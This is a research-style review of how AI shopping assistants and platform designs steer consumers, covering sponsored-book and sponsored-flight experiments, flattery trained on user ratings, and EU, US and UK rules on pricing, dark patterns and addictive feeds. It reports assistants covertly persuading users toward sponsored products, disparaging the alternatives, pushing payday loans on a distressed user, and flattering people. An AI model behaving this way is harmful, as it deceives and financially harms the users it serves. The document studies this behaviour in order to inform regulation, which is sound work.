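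Letting customers make the final choice brings back mistakes in comparing products. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that an assistant can rank the best product first and still lead a customer to a worse one through the alternative it displays alongside. Letting the assistant buy removes that error but leaves the customer relying entirely on its judgement.

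### Sponsored books and real readers

The clearest evidence from real people comes from an experiment by Salvi and colleagues. In January and February 2026, they asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. One in five of the books they saw was randomly chosen to be sponsored. Some people used a search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to an assistant running on one of five models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3 235b), and the assistant's instructions varied.

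The detection score in the table is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22% | 3% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 27% | 4% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61% | 18% |
| The same, with a warning and "sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
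| Assistant told to persuade without being noticed | 41% | 10% |

Replacing search with conversation barely changed how often readers chose sponsored books. They chose them much more often when the assistant was instructed to persuade, and this effect didn't differ significantly among the five models. The models praised the sponsored books, but readers were most likely to choose one when the assistant had attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. Readers can check exaggerated praise against a book's reviews, but they have no reason to look up a book that the assistant has made sound dull.

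Readers chose a sponsored book about 6 percentage points less often with the warning and labels, but this difference could be due to chance. The margin of error also includes a reduction of around 12 points, so labels may help somewhat. Even with a reduction that large, about half of the readers would have chosen a sponsored book.

It is less clear whether the readers lost anything. Before learning about the sponsorship, they could swap their book for $1, and between 30 and 39 per cent kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. After they learned about it, about 5 percentage points fewer kept the book in the groups that had faced persuasion. Salvi and his co-authors conclude that the assistants had genuinely convinced readers.

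But people made both decisions before reading the book, so they could judge only how good it seemed, which is what persuasion changes. The test also misses some losses, since someone steered from a book worth $6 to her to one worth $3 would keep either one. And because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, these were as good as the others on average. Outside the experiment, sponsored books could be worse, because a publisher with a weak book might pay more for promotion than one whose book sells well without it. As with mistake-based steering, the assistant made a product seem better without making it more valuable.

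### Dearer flights and payday loans

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, used simulated conversations to repeat a study by Wu and colleagues in which a travel assistant's hidden instructions mentioned a sponsorship deal with certain airlines. The user wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the assistant could recommend a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one at $500 to $700 on a similar schedule. Ten openly available models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight 47 per cent of the time on average. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so 61 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 45 per cent.

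Another test instructed the assistant to promote payday lenders and had the user describe being in financial distress. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mentioned such a lender favourably or neutrally in nearly all of their 200 replies. A keyword count flagged every reply, and a manual check of a sample suggested that under 2 per cent of flagged replies were warnings. The ten open models mentioned a payday lender favourably or neutrally in about 96 per cent of conversations.

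Allouah and his co-authors had found that AI buyers were less likely to choose products with a "sponsored" label. The travel assistant behaved differently because its instructions made the sponsorship deal part of its job, whereas the AI buyers were shopping for the customer and saw the label as information about a product.

When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, recommendations of the more expensive, sponsored flight fell to 1 per cent with the open models and to zero with the two OpenAI models. A table works well for flights because price and schedule fit into columns, but it would help less with novels. The user also has to think to ask for one, and many may not see a reason to. When Salvi's assistants were told to persuade readers and there were no labels, fewer than a quarter of those readers noticed any bias. The two OpenAI models are old, though some of the open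 ones came out in 2026.

### What a warning has to tell people

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a more specific warning, though on political opinions rather than purchases. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a GPT-5.6 Terra chatbot that argued for a policy. Among those who saw no warning, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated made no difference (13.1 points). This isn't surprising, as at least 98 per cent of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI. Support rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which also saw the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

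This may explain why Salvi's labels had so little effect. They identified the sponsored books but didn't tell readers that the assistant would disparage the others. Specific warnings can also fail. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people who talked to a flattering chatbot. One banner told them that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its effect on them. People may find it harder to allow for a general tendency to flatter than for a stated goal.

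A warning that reduces a sponsored assistant's influence doesn't always improve decisions. Someone who discounts everything the assistant recommends will also turn down products that suit her. A shopping experiment would have to measure what people thought of their purchases months later to show whether the warning had helped.

### Training on approval

An assistant can mislead people even when no sponsor is involved. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more flattering. The updated model praised poor ideas and encouraged people's doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

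OpenAI said on 2 May that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. The update did well in the usual tests, and users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. Its managers had inferred from users' behaviour that they were happy with the update, just as a video site's managers do when they take longer sessions as a sign of happier users.

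OpenAI promised to test for flattery before future releases and to delay a launch if the tests found a problem. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that flattering replies had fallen from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent in tests designed to provoke them. Many users then complained that the new model was cold. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers and made GPT-5 warmer. Some of those users may have had good reason to value a friendly tone, but we can't tell from complaints alone whether users missed the warmth or the flattery.

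Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the problem comes from companies asking for feedback too soon. Training typically rewards the answer people prefer at the time, while regret or progress may take weeks to appear. They propose that every developer offer an optional mode trained and tested on those later outcomes. Users could choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them. A shopper, for example, could ask it to argue against a purchase. The paper does not settle how to gather enough delayed feedback for training, and some people who would benefit most from a challenge may never switch the mode on.

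### Advertising and checkout

Companies that run AI assistants now have advertisers to please as well as users. According to Maier and colleagues, Google put advertisements into its AI-written search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025 and had extended them to eleven more countries by December. OpenAI started piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly earning money at an annual rate of about $100 million. When OpenAI announced the pilot, it said that advertisements would be labelled and separate from the answers, and wouldn't influence them.

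OpenAI had already introduced Instant Checkout in September 2025, which let Americans buy from some online sellers within a ChatGPT conversation. Sellers paid OpenAI a fee on each completed purchase. OpenAI said the fee didn't affect which products ChatGPT showed, but when several sellers offered the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they had Instant Checkout.

If advertisements stay out of the answers, the closest match in the eBook experiment is the assistant with neutral descriptions, which swayed few people. It had the same interface as the assistant told to persuade and differed only in its hidden instructions, so users could not have told from the layout which one they were using.

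## Limits on design: what the evidence supports and what laws have done

People can't see an assistant's hidden instructions or the formula behind a ranking, so they can't easily avoid a design that works against them. Some governments therefore restrict the designs. The broadest of these laws is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms.

| Limit | Problem it addresses | Main examples | A recent step |
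|---|---|---|---|
| Full prices from the start | Hidden prices | US fee rule, UK ban on drip pricing | UK provisional finding against viagogo, November 2026 |
| Ban on manipulative interfaces | Purchases people didn't intend | DSA Article 25, US subscription law | Amazon Prime settlement, September 2025 |
| Limits on steering data | Steering by people's mistakes | EU limits on targeted advertising | US inquiry into personalised prices, October 2026 |
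| Feed without profiling | Wrong guesses about tastes | DSA Article 38 | Dutch order against Meta, October 2025 |
| Transparency or accuracy | Misleading recommendations | DSA Article 27 | UK investigations of misleading reviews, 2026 |
| Duty of loyalty | Conflicts of interest | US proposal for brokers and advisers | Withdrawn, June 2025 |
| Limits on addictive design | Temptation | DSA, US state laws | EU preliminary finding against TikTok, November 2026 |

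### Full prices from the start

In Gabaix and Laibson's model, a company wins no business by exposing a rival's hidden charges. A rule that applies to every seller avoids this problem, at least for compulsory charges.

The American rule took effect on 12 May 2025. Sellers must display the total price more prominently than other prices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) defines the total price as "the maximum total of all fees or charges a consumer must pay". The FTC's *StubHub Complaint* explains that the rule covers only live-event tickets and short-term lodging. The total need not include optional extras, so the hotel in Gabaix and Laibson's example could comply fully and still profit from guests who forget about parking and room service.

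StubHub, which had found in its own experiment that hiding fees raised spending by a fifth, was an early target of enforcement. The FTC alleged that StubHub left compulsory fees out of its advertised prices just after the rule took effect, when demand for American football tickets was high. StubHub agreed to pay $10 million, which will go to people who bought tickets between 12 and 14 May 2025. The settlement also requires StubHub to show the total price of anything it sells, which goes further than the rule.

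The FTC is also targeting fees in other industries. The law firm Hudson Cook reports that the agency sent warning letters to 97 car dealerships and 13 suppliers of property-management software, and has begun work on a rule for rented housing. The travel app Hopper agreed to pay $35 million to settle an FTC complaint about fees, according to Law360's *Travel App Hopper To Pay $35M To Settle FTC Fee Complaint*.

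Britain's ban on drip pricing, which means adding compulsory charges during checkout, applies to consumer businesses generally. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can enforce it without going to court and can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, according to White & Case's *Hidden fees, real consequences*. In one early case, the CMA fined the AA's driving schools £4.2 million for adding a £3 fee late in the booking. More than 80,000 customers are due a refund, according to CMS's *AA receives a juggernaut sized fine from the CMA*. A flat fee added late makes the AA look cheaper than a school that advertises its full price, though it doesn't distort the choice between two of the AA's own lessons.

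Britain has penalised StubHub too, with a fine of nearly £900,000 and refunds for more than 50,000 fans (Young, 2026, *StubHub stung for nearly £900k as the CMA cracks down*). The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had used AI agents to search companies' online checkouts for breaches, according to Osborne Clarke's *CMA issues first fines under its new UK direct consumer enforcement powers* (2026).

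By October 2026 the CMA had opened 20 consumer investigations and settled seven of its first eight online pricing cases (Cochrane, 2026, *Direct consumer enforcement*). In the eighth, the CMA (2026) provisionally found in November that the ticket site viagogo had added booking fees and taxes late in the process. It warned that fans might "buy tickets they might not otherwise have selected", the error seen in the StubHub experiment. That month the CMA also told online shops to include unavoidable delivery fees in the total price at every stage (Wraight, 2026, *CMA tells online retailers to show mandatory delivery fees*).

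Refunds are a poor measure of what buyers gain from these rules, because they also go to people who would have bought the same ticket had they seen the full price from the start. StubHub's experiment is still the better evidence of that gain.

### Bans on manipulative interfaces

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. But it doesn't apply to practices already covered by older EU consumer and data-protection laws, so many sales tricks fall outside it. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the DSA, partly because X sold blue "verified" badges without properly checking who the buyers were, which misled users about other people's accounts rather than about a purchase.

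In the largest case about purchases, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Amazon of enrolling millions of people in its Prime subscription without their clear consent and of making it hard to cancel. Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. It also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

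The settlement used low usage to identify customers who hadn't wanted Prime. Automatic refunds went to people who had joined through the disputed pages and used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period. This resembles using attendance records to identify people who misjudged a gym membership. The rule will miss some people who joined by mistake, because someone who discovers she is paying for Prime may start using the free delivery. Refunds will also go to some people who joined knowingly and then rarely ordered anything.

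Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment suggests that such bans will be hardest to apply to mild designs. The milder of the two designs they tested led many people to accept the offer without causing much anger, so regulators who rely on complaints may never hear about others like it. Every layout has some influence, so regulators can't demand a perfectly neutral page, but they can require that refusing take no more steps than accepting and that leaving be as easy as joining. Both are easy to check without knowing what the customer really wanted.

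British rules to make subscriptions easier to cancel are due in January 2027, according to Cochrane. The CMA is investigating how Microsoft told subscribers about changes to its Microsoft 365 plans, including the addition of the AI assistant Copilot.

### Limits on the data used for steering

Heidhues and colleagues would let platforms steer people using only the interests they declared and the searches they started, provided regulators also tackle hidden prices. Their example is a site that recommends concerts to someone who has listed her favourite kinds of music and is looking for an event.

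Suppose that, in their model, the average product in a whole catalogue is worth −2 to a buyer, net of its price. If a platform filters out everything she would refuse, her loss rises from 0.05 to 0.68 per offer. If she instead searches for concerts, and the average concert is worth 0 to her net of its price, the same filter raises her gain from 0.28 to 0.56 per offer. The search limits the platform to a category in which her purchases are good for her on average, so showing her what she is likely to buy helps her, as long as prices don't rise. Steering also saves her time if she was going to search anyway.

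But a search for a loan or an investment may identify the people most likely to overrate the product. The people who saw Google's advertisements for fraudulent investments had started the search themselves. The proposal is therefore more convincing for concerts and shoes than for loans and investments. People can also be wrong about the interests they declare. Someone who lists marathon running because she would like to be a runner may get a year of advertisements for running shoes she has no use for.

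Regulators would also have to check that platforms weren't using other data. Heidhues and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers vary what an artificial user searches for and compare the advertisements that appear. In 2012, Wills and Tatar used this method to show that Google was targeting advertisements by health and sexual orientation, against its own policy. The test works best when investigators know which data to vary, so it would be harder to apply to a system that combines thousands of weak signals.

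Existing laws are much narrower than the proposal. The DSA bans platforms from targeting advertisements with profiles built on sensitive data, such as health or religion, and from showing children advertisements based on profiling. It doesn't limit ordinary recommendations to interests that users have declared.

Steering does more harm when companies can charge each person what a product seems worth to that person. In October 2026 the FTC ordered Delta Air Lines, Walmart and other companies to say whether they use personal data to set individual prices (Williams, 2026, *FTC orders Delta, Walmart and others to disclose how consumer data influences*). The orders seek information and don't restrict the practice. A 2014 study cited by Heidhues and colleagues found little personalised pricing in the United States.

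### A feed without profiling

Article 38 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. This could help people whose tastes the recommender infers wrongly, or who don't want to be profiled.

Heidhues and colleagues doubt that the people who most need the option of unpersonalised suggestions would choose it. If a buyer overrates everything a platform shows her, its suggestions will look better to her than unpersonalised ones. For example, if the average product is worth −2 to her and the platform shows her products that she overrates by 3, they will seem worth 1 on average. She loses far more than she would from random offers, but she has good reason to think that the platform knows her taste.

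Figures on how many people choose non-profiled feeds would be useful, but the DSA doesn't require platforms to include them in their transparency reports. Low uptake would also be hard to interpret, because people might like personalised feeds for good reasons, overrate them, or be unable to find the setting. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled, in a case brought by the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, that Facebook and Instagram had made the non-profiled feed too hard to keep. The apps went back to the profiled feed when users closed and reopened them, and the court ordered Meta to remember users' choices. Uptake figures from before such a change would be weak evidence of what people prefer.

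People who do switch won't necessarily see things they value more. Twitter users liked chronological posts about as much as posts chosen for engagement, and Wayfair shoppers did better with personalised rankings than with a list of bestsellers. Article 38 lets people choose recommendations that aren't based on profiling, which some will value for its own sake, but it doesn't require platforms to rank anything by true value.

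### Transparency and mandated accuracy

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main factors behind their recommendations. A stricter law could forbid platforms from recommending a product to people it doesn't suit. Peitz and Sobolev show that such a law can help or backfire, depending on who the customers are.

In the model's running example, a product costs 75 to supply and is worth 90 to each of 90 flexible buyers. Of the 60 picky buyers, half value it at 110 and half at 30, and only the platform knows which are which. Without regulation, the platform recommends the product to ten picky buyers it doesn't suit, which wastes 450 in total. Suppose a law forbids those ten recommendations.

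The best outcome would be for the seller to keep its price at 90 and sell through the platform to the flexible buyers and the 30 well-matched picky ones. But once recommendations are honest, the seller could instead charge the picky buyers 110 on the platform and sell to everyone else on its own website. The platform would keep only 720 after giving the seller enough profit to prevent this. It therefore gives up the flexible buyers and takes all the profit from the 30 picky ones, which earns it 1,050. The 90 flexible buyers then use the website, and each suffers an inconvenience worth 10, so the law causes a waste of 900 while preventing one of 450.

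The result depends on how many buyers are picky:

- Below about 34 per cent, the law works as intended. Well-matched picky buyers pay 90 for something worth 110 to them.
- Between about 34 and 57 per cent, it backfires, as in the example.
- Above 57 per cent, it changes nothing, because the platform would have made honest recommendations anyway.

In the example, the platform bears the whole loss. Its profit falls from 1,500 to 1,050, while the seller earns 450 with or without the law. Peitz and Sobolev find that requiring accuracy never reduces consumer surplus in their model, so a regulator who cares only about buyers could still adopt the law. The flexible buyers in the example are no worse off, because the website's lower price makes up for the inconvenience.

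A regulator could also limit the platform's share of the profit. In the example, a cap of two-thirds would keep the flexible buyers on the platform. But if between 50 and 57 per cent of buyers were picky, no cap would prevent the loss. A cap without the accuracy rule could make matters worse, because it would encourage platforms to inflate recommendations more often.

In theory, a regulator can do better still by linking recommendations to the price. In the example, the platform would have to make honest recommendations if the seller charged 86.25, and recommend the product to everyone if it charged anything else. The seller would then choose 86.25, nobody would get an unsuitable product, and all the buyers would gain. But to find that price, the regulator would need to know the seller's costs and how many buyers were picky. It would also have to threaten to make recommendations useless whenever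 a seller charged a different price.

Gao and Ma (2026) show in *Recommendations with Costly Verification* that helping people check recommendations can also backfire. In their model, a platform earns more from a risky product than from a safe one, and it knows whether the risky product is good. Each customer can trust a recommendation or make some effort, such as reading reviews, to find out the truth. The platform profits from some false recommendations, but too many would prompt people to check.

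In one example, 70 per cent of customers find checking fairly easy, while the rest find it 20 times as hard on average. At first the platform recommends 39 per cent of bad products, because it wants to keep the trust of the larger group. When checking becomes slightly easier for everyone, discouraging the larger group from checking is no longer worthwhile, so the platform concentrates on exploiting the smaller group and recommends 92 per cent of bad products. Consumer welfare falls by 6 per cent.

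This can happen only if the platform commits to a policy in advance. If it decides case by case, making checking easier never increases false recommendations. Even with commitment, easier checking reduces them when few people find checking unusually hard. If checking becomes almost effortless, almost everybody checks, so consumers gain regardless of how many recommendations are false. The risk comes from partial improvements that mostly reach people who were already careful.

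The CMA's work on misleading reviews should make checking easier. Cochrane lists investigations of five companies, including the car site Autotrader and the food-delivery service Just Eat. Gao and Ma's result is a reason to measure what happens to customers who never read reviews, though it doesn't justify tolerating fake ones.

### A duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty addresses the conflict of interest itself by requiring a company to put its customers' interests ahead of its own. In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a similar rule for brokers and investment advisers that use predictive analytics, including AI, to interact with investors. These firms would have had to remove or neutralise any conflict that put their own interests first, and disclosing it wouldn't have been enough. The financial industry objected that the proposal covered too many ordinary tools.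 The agency withdrew it in June 2025. American brokers must still act in a customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, but an app can encourage frequent trading with prompts and animations that may not count as recommendations.

Judging by the models, a company's loyalty to its users isn't enough to protect them, because the company also needs some way to find out what their interests are. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, managers want only to make users happy but still harm them by misreading long sessions.

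A narrower duty would be easier to enforce. An investigator could ask whether a recommendation would change if the company earned the same from every product. The travel assistants that recommended a sponsored flight at more than twice the price of a similar one would fail this test, and so would the book assistants, even though their readers may not have lost anything. An investigator could detect disloyal advice this way without knowing which book a person would enjoy most, but the test would miss advice that harms people by mistake.

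### Limits on addictive design

The European Commission has accused TikTok of two kinds of harmful design. In February 2026, it provisionally found that features such as infinite scroll, which loads new videos without end, could put users into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In November, it said TikTok's recommender could draw people into "rabbit holes" of videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. According to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026), the Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences and stop relying on viewing time.

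TikTok rejects both sets of preliminary findings and could be fined up to 6 per cent of its annual revenue. Officials described the November case as the first in which EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). The Commission opened proceedings against Meta over similar concerns about Facebook and Instagram in May 2024.

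The case against relying on viewing time is strong in theory, because people can spend as long on content they can't resist as on content they value. But viewing time is hard to replace. Kuaishou's figures show that users answer very few survey questions, so TikTok would probably have to predict most people's explicit preferences from their behaviour, and viewing time is among the most informative behavioural data it has. The Commission will have to decide whether using viewing time to make those predictions still counts as relying on it.

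TikTok has a "not interested" button, but the Commission considers it ineffective at reducing harmful recommendations. Shirali's model suggests that such a signal can help users a great deal, but only if the algorithm responds to it. A regulator could test whether TikTok's algorithm does by pressing the button on trial accounts and counting how many similar videos appear afterward.

There is less evidence on infinite scroll itself. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, regular breaks help users when content is very moreish but waste their time when it isn't, so a compulsory break would suit some feeds and users better than others. Limits that people set for themselves have better support. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, most people who were offered limits they couldn't cancel on impulse used them. A law could require every large platform to offer such limits without forcing anyone to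 use them.

American states have concentrated on children. California and New York passed laws in 2024 that restrict personalised "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let California enforce most of its law, except a rule about hiding like counts. New York's restrictions take effect 180 days after its attorney general issues final rules. The experiments on limits and deactivation recruited adults, so they are weak evidence about how these laws will affect children.

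Lawsuits can also change designs. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their apps had harmed her as a child, and awarded her $6 million. The companies said they would appeal. The verdict is consistent with the small average benefits that adults got from leaving Facebook or Instagram, because a design can seriously harm a few people while doing little harm to most.

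The EU has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act. The law firm Pinsent Masons expects it to tackle subscription traps and drip pricing, and the Commission has said it also intends to cover addictive design. The act will create no duties until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

### The case against restricting choice

*Behavioral Economics, Consumer Choice, and Regulatory Agencies*, published by the free-market Mercatus Center, argues that agencies wrongly count the removal of options as a benefit. It cites Viscusi and Gayer's finding that correcting drivers' supposed irrationality accounted for 87 per cent of the claimed benefits of American fuel-economy standards, while the domestic benefit of lower greenhouse-gas emissions accounted for only about 1 per cent. A driver who understands fuel costs may still prefer a cheaper or roomier car, and the standards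 make that car harder to buy.

The paper also raises a concern about poorer households. It cites Todd Zywicki's argument that bank overdrafts are expensive but can be the best option for someone with a bad credit history, who might otherwise go to a pawnshop or payday lender. It also notes that regulators have biases too. They may overreact to a rare disaster because it looks predictable afterwards, or focus so much on one goal that they overlook the costs.

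Much of this is right about rules that remove products. In the most favourable simulation of the proposal to limit each Medicare insurer to two drug plans, informed members still lost an average of $37. In the experiments on paternalism, well-meaning people also restricted others' choices according to their own tastes. The claimed fuel savings may be real, since American car owners in one experiment overvalued the less efficient of two cars by an average of $135 a year. But the error varied widely between people, and an agency that treats everybody as equally mistaken will overstate the benefits of a standard.

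The objection is much weaker against most of the limits in this section, because they leave every product on sale. A fan who always allowed for StubHub's fee loses nothing by seeing it earlier. The Mercatus paper itself accepts misleading advertising as a traditional reason to regulate, and a price that leaves out a compulsory fee is hard to distinguish from misleading advertising.

Limits on the data platforms use to steer buyers are harder to justify, because people who choose well may lose useful recommendations. Heidhues and colleagues argue that when a platform can adjust prices, fallible buyers can lose almost any amount, while buyers who see through the steering gain little at best. Steering could then be harmful overall even if only a small share of buyers were fallible. But if prices don't adjust, careful buyers benefit from recommendations based on what appeals to them, and a strict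 limit could harm them more than it helps everyone else.

A regulator can sometimes protect people without removing an option, but only if the company that profits from one answer can't shape how they choose. Since 2010, for example, American banks have needed a customer's consent before charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and one-off card payments. Zywicki's careful borrower can still sign up. But the banks design the request for consent, and the legal scholar Lauren Willis argued in 2013 that they had persuaded many of their heaviest overdraft users to agree.

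Regulators can make mistakes too, but the alternative to a regulator's design is usually a company's, and the company may earn more when customers choose badly. Procedures can also limit the damage from regulators' mistakes. If the CMA proceeds against viagogo, three people will make the final decision, at least two of whom have had no part in the investigation since its launch, and viagogo can appeal to a court. These procedures give some protection against investigators overlooking other explanations in a single case, but they don't help if the rule itself is mistaken. Only evidence about what happens to buyers can reveal that.
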